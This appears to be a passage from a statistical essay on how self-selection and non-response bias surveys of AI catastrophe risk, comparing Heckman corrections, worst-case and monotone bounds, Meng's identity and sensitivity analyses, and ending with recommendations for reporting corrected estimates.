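| | Michigan exam | Norwegian survey | Response to the 2023 AI survey | Entry into AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share observed | 64% | 46% to 52% | 15% | 2% |
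| λ at that share | 0.58 | 0.87 to 0.77 | 1.55 | 2.42 |
| Change produced by the instrument | 10 to 13 points | 6 points | Unknown | No instrument yet |
| Best predictor of the missing answers | Other test scores | Age, schooling and similar | Career details | Beliefs before entry, mostly unrecorded |

The corrected average is the model's prediction at a λ of zero. To reach zero, the model has to extrapolate about twice as far for the 2023 survey as for the Norwegian one, and about three times as far when correcting for entry. AI risk is therefore the harder case in every row that allows a comparison.

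Two tests are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Michigan had a smaller share of answers missing than Norway and a larger change in participation, but its Heckman estimates were still worse than the uncorrected ones. The clearest improvement in Michigan came from including a good predictor in the uncorrected regression, which reduced its error by about three quarters. In Norway, the result depended mainly on who the instrument could reach, which no standard measure of an instrument's strength captures.

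A higher response rate doesn't reliably mean a more accurate estimate either. The large incentives in Norway raised participation by 6 percentage points but also raised the error in estimated average earnings from $570 to $930.

### Checks that remain when the answers are missing

An analyst of AI risk has to rely on diagnostics that don't require the missing answers. Michigan and Norway also show which of these diagnostics would have given a warning.

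**The strength of the selection equation** would have given no reason to abandon the correction in Michigan. The joint test of the instruments produced a chi-squared statistic of 184, or 48 after allowing for students in the same county having the same weather, and both are highly significant. A weak result is a good reason to abandon a correction, but a strong one shows only that the instrument affects whether some people enter the sample. It doesn't show whether those people resemble the ones whose participation the instrument can't change.

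The standard error of λ's coefficient measures imprecision, especially once the analyst multiplies it by the distance to a λ of zero. But software calculates it assuming the model is correct, so a wrong model can produce a narrow interval around a wrong answer. A significant coefficient also does not show that the correction is the right size. In Michigan, λ was significant at the 0.1% level in five of the six Heckman models and at the 10% level in the other.

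Analysts often show that their result is stable across specifications. If reasonable changes to the model move the corrected average from 5% to 20%, neither figure is trustworthy, but stability is a much weaker reason to trust a result. In a later working paper, Garlick and Hyman again found that accuracy depended on the choice of predictors and hardly at all on the choice of correction. With poor predictors, then, the methods agreed but were all inaccurate.

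Comparing two instruments would have exposed the problem in Norway without government records, because one gave $6,900 and the other $3,100. Surveyors who randomise payments should therefore randomise reminders too, and calculate the correction separately for each. The two corrections can still agree and be wrong if both instruments miss the same people, such as researchers who think questions about extinction are silly and are unlikely to be persuaded by either $50 or a fifth email.

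**Testing the correction on a known characteristic** is the closest an AI survey could come to the Norwegian test. The organisers of the 2023 survey knew from public sources that too few people in industry had replied. In a future survey with randomised payments, an analyst could pretend not to know where the non-respondents work, apply the correction to the respondents' employers, and see whether it recovers the true share in industry. If the corrected share were further from the truth than the uncorrected one, as happened with earnings in Norway, there would be little reason to trust the same correction for risk estimates. A success would be less informative, because people's views on AI could affect whether they reply in ways that their employer does not.

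### Why scoring forecasts is a different test

Researchers can't use government records to check specialists' estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They can score specialists' other predictions that come true or fail within a year or two, such as how well AI systems will do on a particular benchmark. But a good score on those predictions doesn't show that the specialists' risk estimates need no correction.

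But a selection correction estimates average opinion, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Suppose specialists put the chance that AI will pass some test within a year at 80%, and the whole pool would average 53% if everyone in it had specialised. A correction should return 53%, even if AI passes the test and 80% turns out to be the more accurate forecast.

Surveyors could also test a correction by paying a random sample of non-respondents enough that nearly all of them answer the short-run question about the benchmark. They could then compare those answers with what the correction had predicted. This test would not depend on whether AI passed the benchmark, so the surveyors could include the question about catastrophe as well.

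## Alternatives when the assumptions cannot be defended

An analyst who lacks a credible instrument can still address selection without publishing a doubtful correction. The data alone rule out some values of the target opinion, and adding assumptions weaker than Heckman's rules out more. Researchers can also collect the beliefs of some experts who did not respond.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski worked out what can be learned from a survey without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and 38% of respondents to the question gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. They make up 0.15 × 0.38 = 5.7% of everyone invited. The share of the whole list holding this view is therefore between 5.7%, if no non-respondent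 holds it, and 5.7% + 85% = 90.7%, if every non-respondent does.

The distance between the two limits always equals the non-response rate, so inviting more people would not reduce it unless a larger fraction of them replied. Weighting the answers by age or employer would not reduce it either, because background data leave the limits unchanged unless the analyst also assumes something about what non-respondents think (Dominitz and Manski, 2024, *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*).

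Dominitz and Manski's main example is an American election poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, or 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other voters, Dominitz and Manski get 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The 50.1% is the midpoint of the bounds, which minimizes the largest possible error. They call the 49.3 points the *total margin of error* and want pollsters to publish it.

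The same calculation for the 2023 AI survey gives 48%, plus or minus 42.5 points, while the margin for sampling error alone is under 2 points. The midpoint is higher than the observed 38% only because the formula counts half of the non-respondents as worried. Publishing the two limits would therefore be less misleading than publishing the midpoint.

The replies alone put no useful limits on the median. If the 85% who did not reply would all say 0%, the median is 0%, and if they would all say 100%, it is 100%. Bounds on a median are informative only if more than half of the people invited reply. According to *Skip sequencing* (2008), Manski published bounds for averages in 1989 and for medians and other quantiles in 1994.

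Respondents' mean probability was 9%, so the mean for everyone invited lies between 1.4% and 86%. The average log-odds for everyone invited has no such bounds, because log-odds can take any value. Cortes, Dominitz and Romero (2025), in *Partial identification in ILSA studies of educational achievement*, faced the same problem with test scores that have no natural maximum. One of their solutions is to assume that the absent students' average lies between two percentiles of the observed scores, such as the 5th and the 95th.

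The assumption that no missing answer would fall below the lowest observed one is mild for pupils who missed a test but strong for people who stayed out of AI risk. The lowest answer in the 2026 Summit survey was 5%, so the assumption alone would put outsiders' average Y(1), the belief they would hold as specialists, at 5% or higher. Without it, if 1% of the pool entered the field, the pool's average Y(1) could lie anywhere in a range 99 percentage points wide, even if every specialist gave the same answer.

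### Assuming only a direction

Analysts often know more about the direction of selection than about its size. If they assume that respondents are on average at least as worried as non-respondents, which is called *monotone selection*, the respondents' figure is an upper limit for everyone sampled. Cortes and colleagues illustrate this with an international maths test on which 69% of the pupils tested were proficient. If four in five of the pupils sampled took part, the share for all pupils is between 55% and 75%. If absent pupils are no better at maths than the others, the upper limit falls to 69%.

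For the 2023 survey, the assumption narrows the range from 5.7%–90.7% to 5.7%–38%, while the opposite assumption would narrow it to 38%–90.7%. It is unclear which assumption holds, because both dismissive and frightened researchers may not respond.

The direction of selection is much easier to defend for entry into the field, since hardly anyone argues that people who think AI is safe are the most likely to make a career of AI risk. If more worried people are more likely to enter, and specialists average 25%, then 25% is an upper limit for the average Y(1) of all potential entrants. This only restates the usual complaint about self-selection, and it gives no lower limit.

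A second assumption about direction gives a lower bound. If studying the risk does not lower people's estimates on average, then Y(1), the estimate outsiders would give after studying it, is on average at least as high as their current estimate. With outsiders at 5%, the pool's average is between 5% and 25%, and this range requires neither an instrument nor an assumption of normality. The range is wide, but it excludes the claims that informed outsiders would dismiss the risk or be more worried than the specialists.

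The assumption about how study affects people's estimates is the weak point, because someone who says 5% when the question is unfamiliar might say 1% after reading the arguments and finding them unconvincing. The 5% and 25% figures also come from surveys that asked different questions, so a careful analyst would want both from one questionnaire before publishing this range.

### Why Lee bounds answer a different question

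*Lee bounds* are a popular way of dealing with sample selection in experiments. Lee (2005), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied whether Job Corps, an American training programme, raised wages. A lottery determined which applicants entered the programme, but wages were observed only for people with jobs, and training affected who had a job.

If training raises employment, some of the trained workers would have had no job without it. Lee calculates their share from the employment rates of the trained and untrained groups. He then removes that share of trained workers from the top of their wage distribution and, in a second calculation, from the bottom. The effect of training on the wages of people who would have worked either way lies between the two results.

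The method can give narrow bounds even when much of the data is missing. Ninety weeks into the study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet the bounds on the effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. At the end of four years the bounds were wider, at −2% and 9%, but still much narrower than the worst-case bounds of −74% and 80%.

Lee bounds require two randomised groups and describe a difference between them, so they cannot bound the average opinion of a single population. Neither the method nor Lee and Liu's extension of it provides any information about people who stayed out of the field.

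Trimming bounds could help check whether payment changes people's answers in a payment experiment. In the earlier invented example, 8% of people reply without payment and 15% reply for $50, so the analyst would have to trim 47% of the paid answers. If the standard deviation is 1.5 log-odds units and the two groups have equal averages, the effect of payment on answers could be anywhere from −1.1 to +1.1 units. A shift of 0.1 units was enough to spoil the correction in that example, and the bounds would be too wide to detect a shift that small.

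### How much more likely would worried people have to be to reply?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used a simpler argument in a discussion below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). He took a rounded figure of 40% for the respondents who gave a probability of at least 10%, and supposed that such people had been three times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. To undo this, divide the observed odds by three:

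true odds = (0.40 / 0.60) / 3 = 0.22, which is a share of 18%

Christiano estimated that if people with the opinion in question were three times as likely to respond, the corrected share holding it would be about 20%. He thought that even this revision would be comparable to other errors in the survey, and that a factor of three was implausibly large. The invitation had described the topic as progress in AI. Response rates differed by at most a factor of about 1.5 between demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry, and he expected something similar for opinions. Correcting for a factor of 1.5 in either direction changes 40% to 31% or 50%.

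He also argued against a large effect. A person's view of AI risk is only loosely connected with answering emails, so if it doubled the response rate, many other traits should have equally large effects, and they can't all do so at once.

The commenter Christiano was answering, who had criticised the survey's 15% response rate, was not persuaded. She pointed out that several medical journals expect at least 60%, and that people who already knew of the survey were probably more likely to respond. Christiano based his factor of 1.5 on career details, which are little guide to how much people's opinions affect whether they respond, and she offered no factor of her own, so neither had evidence about the size of that effect. She suggested offering $100 to a random sample of 4,000 people instead. Grace replied that the organisers had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered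 the response rate. Researchers who plan to pay for a high response rate should first test whether the amount they offer raises it.

The worst-case lower bound, a 5.7% share of worried researchers among everyone invited, requires that every worried researcher replied and about 10% of the others did. Few people would believe such a tenfold difference in response rates. If the rates differ by at most a factor of three in either direction, the observed 38% implies a true share between 17% and 65%.

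In Aronow and Lee's general version of this idea, the analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on anyone's chance of selection and lets the chances vary freely between them. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) narrows the resulting bounds by adding assumptions about the distribution of the population's answers, for example that it is symmetric.

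The approach restores some information about the median. If nobody is more than *r* times as likely to reply as anyone else, the median for everyone invited lies between the 1/(1 + *r*) and *r*/(1 + *r*) quantiles of the respondents' answers. When *r* is 3, these are the 25th and 75th percentiles. When *r* is 1.5, they are the 40th and 60th. In the 2023 survey, the 40th percentile was just under 5%, and the 60th was somewhere between 5% and just under 10%. So if Christiano's guess is right, the published median of 5% is not far from the median for everyone invited.

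Response factors work poorly for entry into the field because, like the weights in the shadow-variable method, they can't represent beliefs that no specialist holds. If an analyst thinks that many potential entrants would answer 1%, but no specialist gives that answer, the analyst needs a model of beliefs that do not appear in the data.

### Fixing the selection correlation

Heckman's model can still be useful if the analyst stops trying to estimate the selection correlation, ρ. In *Inference for Non-random Samples*, Copas and Li (1997) recommend adding a parameter for the degree of non-randomness to a standard model and checking how the conclusions change as that parameter moves away from zero. They found that allowing for non-randomness increases the uncertainty of estimates, sometimes substantially.

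Copas (2022), in *Akaike Memorial Lecture 2020*, explains why he came to distrust estimates of ρ. In the 1980s, a hospital was comparing two kinds of kidney dialysis. Among patients on the new treatment, those who joined the trial later spent fewer days in hospital. He fitted one model in which hospital stays really were getting shorter, and another in which the trend came entirely from doctors choosing different patients for the new treatment.

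The two models predicted almost exactly the same line because λ was nearly straight over the range of the data, so no statistical test could distinguish them. Copas concludes that the choice between them has to be based on information from outside the data, in that case knowledge of how the doctors assigned patients.

For AI risk, the calculation uses the formula *average* = *xβ* + *ρσλ*. The next table assumes that specialists average 25% and that beliefs in the pool have a standard deviation σ of 1.5 log-odds units. With 1% entry and a ρ of 0.5, *ρσ* is 0.75 and the result is 4.3%, the same as for the normal curve in the earlier comparison of distributions.

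| Share of the pool that enters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 25% | 13% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 11% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

The corrected average depends more on ρ than on the entry rate, which helps because nobody knows exactly how large the pool is. The average falls by a factor of four or more across each row, as ρ changes. A hundredfold change in the entry rate, shown down each column, has less effect except where ρ is high.

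σ describes the spread of beliefs in the whole pool, but a survey measures the spread among specialists, which selection makes smaller. With 1% entry and a ρ of 0.8, a σ of 1.5 implies that specialists' answers have a standard deviation of just under 1. Judging by the Summit's answers, it is about 1.3. If the analyst holds the specialists' spread at 1.3 and derives σ from it, the corrected averages become 14%, 4.5% and 0.5% instead of 13%, 4.3% and 1.3%. The difference is small until ρ is high.

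Readers may find a *tipping point* easier to use than a table. With 1% entry and a σ of 1.5, a ρ of 0.27 would lower the specialists' 25% to 10%, and a ρ of 0.46 would lower it to 5%. A critic who attributes almost all of the specialists' concern to self-selection can then say whether selection that strong is credible.

### A version without the normal curve

The table above inherits Heckman's distributional assumptions, and other distributions would give other numbers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, offers an identity that avoids them. For any group of people who end up in a dataset, by whatever process:

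group's average − population's average = *r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the group, σ is the standard deviation of answers across the population, and *r* is the correlation between the answer and a variable that equals 1 for people in the group and 0 for everyone else. The identity is algebraic, so it holds exactly for every distribution as long as people report their beliefs accurately.

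Meng writes this correlation as ρ, but it differs from Heckman's ρ and is much smaller when few people are selected. At 1% entry, a Heckman correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of 0.13. Even an *r* of 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, would be enough to make a true average of 14% appear as the specialists' 25%.

For the 2016 American presidential election, he estimated *r* at about −0.005 for willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump. Even with so small an *r*, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a proper random sample of about 400.

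In the 2023 AI survey, *f* is 0.15 and the square root is 2.4. If *r* were 0.05, 32% of everyone invited would give 10% or more, instead of 38%, and the survey's thousands of answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 70 people. Christiano's factor of three corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23, and his preferred factor of 1.5 to about 0.08.

The identity doesn't determine *r*, and computing *r* would require the missing answers. The identity helps convert evidence about selection in one setting into a correction in another.

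### Arguing for a range

A sensitivity analysis that allows every ρ from 0 to 1 is nearly as uninformative as a worst-case bound. *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (2022) quotes Cinelli and Hazlett's warning that the hardest part of sensitivity analysis is connecting the formal results to what researchers know about their subject. Copas similarly says that ρ has no clear interpretation in terms of the problem at hand.

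One remedy is to translate ρ into people's chances of entering the field. For each value of ρ, the next table compares these chances for two potential entrants, one with a Y(1) one standard deviation above the pool's average and the other with a Y(1) one standard deviation below it. The calculations again assume a 1% entry rate and a σ of 1.5.

| ρ | Pool's average | Higher belief | Lower belief | Chance of entry, higher relative to lower |
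|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 40% | 3% | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 17% | 1% | 32 times |
| 0.8 | 1.3% | 6% | 0.3% | about 58,000 times |

A ρ of 0.8 now looks hard to defend, because it implies that someone who would say 6% is tens of thousands of times more likely to enter AI safety than someone who would say 0.3%. People also take jobs in the field because the research is interesting or because a friend works there. Ratios of 3 and 32 both seem possible.

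Selection measured at one stage gives a rough idea of the lower end of the range for ρ. Among applicants to the MATS fellowship, about 8.6% made a mentor's list, and the correlation between making a list and agreeing with the programme's ranking of AI risks was 0.14. Meng's identity then puts the chosen applicants' average agreement score 0.46 standard deviations above that of all applicants, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.25 in a normal model. The score is not a risk estimate. The figure also leaves out selection before people apply, so 0.25 is more likely to be too low than too high for the pool as a whole.

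To set an upper limit on ρ, an analyst could rule out values that give implausible averages. *Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (2026) formalises this for medical trials. Clinical experts state a plausible range for the average outcome, and the analyst keeps only the parameter values that produce averages within it. Asking AI experts for the plausible range of an average opinion would be nearly circular. The analyst could instead assume that studying AI risk does not lower people's estimates. The pool's average Y(1) then cannot be below the 5% that outsiders give now, which rules out any ρ above 0.46.

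Together these arguments suggest a ρ between 0.25 and 0.46, and a pool average between 5% and 11%. These ranges only illustrate how to argue for a value of ρ, because the entry rate and the spread are assumptions and each end of the range has an obvious weakness. The advantage over estimating ρ is that critics can see which step to dispute.

For readers who want one number, the analyst can assign probabilities to the parameters that the data cannot identify, using the Bayesian method described in *Incorporating prior beliefs about selection bias into the analysis of randomized trials*. If every ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally likely, the table's assumptions give a median of 4.3% and a 90% range of 1.5% to 12%. Surveying ten times as many specialists would hardly narrow that range, because almost all of its width comes from the prior.

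### Paying outsiders to study the subject

With all of these methods, researchers try to infer what outsiders would believe if they were as well informed as specialists. They could instead inform some outsiders and then ask what they believe.

In this design, the organisers draw names at random from a list, such as the authors at large machine learning conferences. They ask each person for a risk estimate, pay them to study the subject for 40 hours, and ask again. With 300 participants at $100 an hour, the payments would total $1.2 million. If the final answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds units and an average of 10%, the 95% interval for the average runs from 8.6% to 11.6%.

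That is far narrower than any interval a Heckman correction is likely to produce, because it requires no extrapolation to a λ of zero. The change in participants' answers also estimates how much of the gap between specialists and outsiders comes from learning, and the difference that remains between participants and specialists estimates how much comes from selection.

Many people will decline 40 hours of work. If the organisers asked everyone for their views before offering the job, they would have first answers from those who declined and could check whether more worried people were more likely to accept. They could also randomise the pay, which would provide an instrument for taking part.

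A subtler problem is that whoever chooses the reading list can influence the result, and participants may guess what their employer hopes to hear. The organisers could ask specialists who are worried about AI risk to compile one list and sceptics to compile another, then assign participants to the lists at random. If the two groups' risk estimates ended up at 20% and 3%, the estimates would reflect the reading lists more than the risk. A third group, paid to study something unrelated, would show how much opinions changed because of news in the meantime.

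Forty hours of reading also differs from five years in the field, so the study would not exactly measure the average Y(1). It would measure the informed belief of people who have considered the main arguments, which is close to what critics of self-selection want.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Nobody appears to have run that study, but the Forecasting Research Institute has organised several projects that resemble parts of it. The largest, the 2022 tournament mentioned earlier, ran from June to October and brought together superforecasters and experts on existential risks, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 169 forecasters, split almost evenly between the two groups. They deliberated in four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

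Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that months of paid debate produced minimal convergence between the AI experts, whose median probability of extinction was 3%, and the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%. This suggests that arguments were not enough to close the gap. The experts' odds were about eight times as high, a difference of 2.1 log-odds units. Both groups answered the same question in the same months, so this gap does not come from wording or dates, unlike the gap between the Summit and the AI Impacts survey.

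Both the experts and the superforecasters are still selected groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Superforecasters earn their title on short-range questions, where predicting against dramatic change is usually right, and they may carry that habit over to forecasts about extinction. They are outsiders to AI risk, but they are not a random sample of the people who could have entered the field.

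The persuasion effect is also ambiguous. The tournament covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change along with AI, so nobody studied AI risk for the whole period. Participants heard the case for concern from rivals whom the organisers paid to be persuasive, which may have made them more resistant to it. The small change in estimates is evidence that confident forecasters learn little, and it casts some doubt on the assumption that studying AI risk raises estimates.

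The superforecasters' forecasts cannot be assumed to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters underestimated it more. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, compared with 24.6% from experts. The forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released.

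### An adversarial collaboration and a standing panel

In 2023 the institute followed up with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 22 participants based on their opinions. The concerned half were all experts, and the sceptical half were mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), gives a median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 of 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group.

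Because the organisers chose people for their views, the average of all 22 does not estimate the opinion of any wider group. The project does provide evidence about how learning more about AI risk changes people's views. The sceptics studied the subject in much more depth than tournament participants could, and committed opponents explained the case for concern to them, yet their estimates still ended far below 1%. But people recruited as sceptics are presumably among the hardest to persuade, so a randomly chosen engineer's estimate might move further.

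The institute's current project no longer includes a debate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

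Selection by belief is probably weaker in this panel than among the Summit's attendees, because an economist or a computer scientist can qualify without any view on catastrophe. It may be stronger among the think-tank staff, some of whom presumably took up AI policy out of concern. Everyone also had to agree to answer questions every month, which will appeal to people interested in the subject. Although the panel includes no course of study, people who forecast AI that regularly will tend to read more about it, so their later answers may no longer represent people in the same profession who never joined.

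The panel's most useful feature for a selection correction is that it follows the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth wave repeated a question from the first. If a panellist later moves into AI risk, the institute will have a record of what that person expected beforehand. Such records will be few. If 1% of about 1,400 panellists made that move, there would be 14. The institute could collect more by adding a standard question about extinction and recruiting doctoral students, who have yet to choose their careers.

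### What to report

Anyone who publishes a corrected estimate of AI risk, or decides against one, should give readers enough information to disagree with the choice. A complete report would do the following:

1. **Define the target.** Name the population and say whether the figure describes what its members believe now or what they would believe as specialists. Give the exact question, its date, and whether the result is a mean, a median or a share.
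2. **Put the uncorrected figure first**, with the number of people invited, the number who answered, and how the organisers found them.
3. **Treat field entry and survey response separately.** Say which of them the correction addresses and what the other could still do to the result.
4. **Give worst-case bounds for at least one share**, such as the share of people who put the risk at 10% or more. Then add assumptions one at a time and show how far each narrows the range.
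5. **Describe the instrument, if there is one.** Report how much it changed the chance of selection, which people it could not have influenced, and why it should have no other link with belief.
6. **Show how far the model extrapolates.** Give the values of λ in the data and the standard error of the average at a λ of zero. The significance of λ's coefficient is not a substitute.
7. **Vary ρ whether or not the model estimated it.** Choose the range before looking at the results, explain it in terms of people's chances of entering or replying, and state the ρ at which the conclusion would change.
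8. **Repeat the analysis with a different distribution**, and with different replacements for answers of 0%.
9. **Release the data needed to redo the work**, including each respondent's incentive group and response date, with the number of people invited to each group.
10. **Leave out the corrected figure if reasonable choices give very different answers.** If the corrected average is 13% at one defensible ρ and 4% at another, publish the range and the reasons for it. A single number in the abstract is the one that newspapers will quote.
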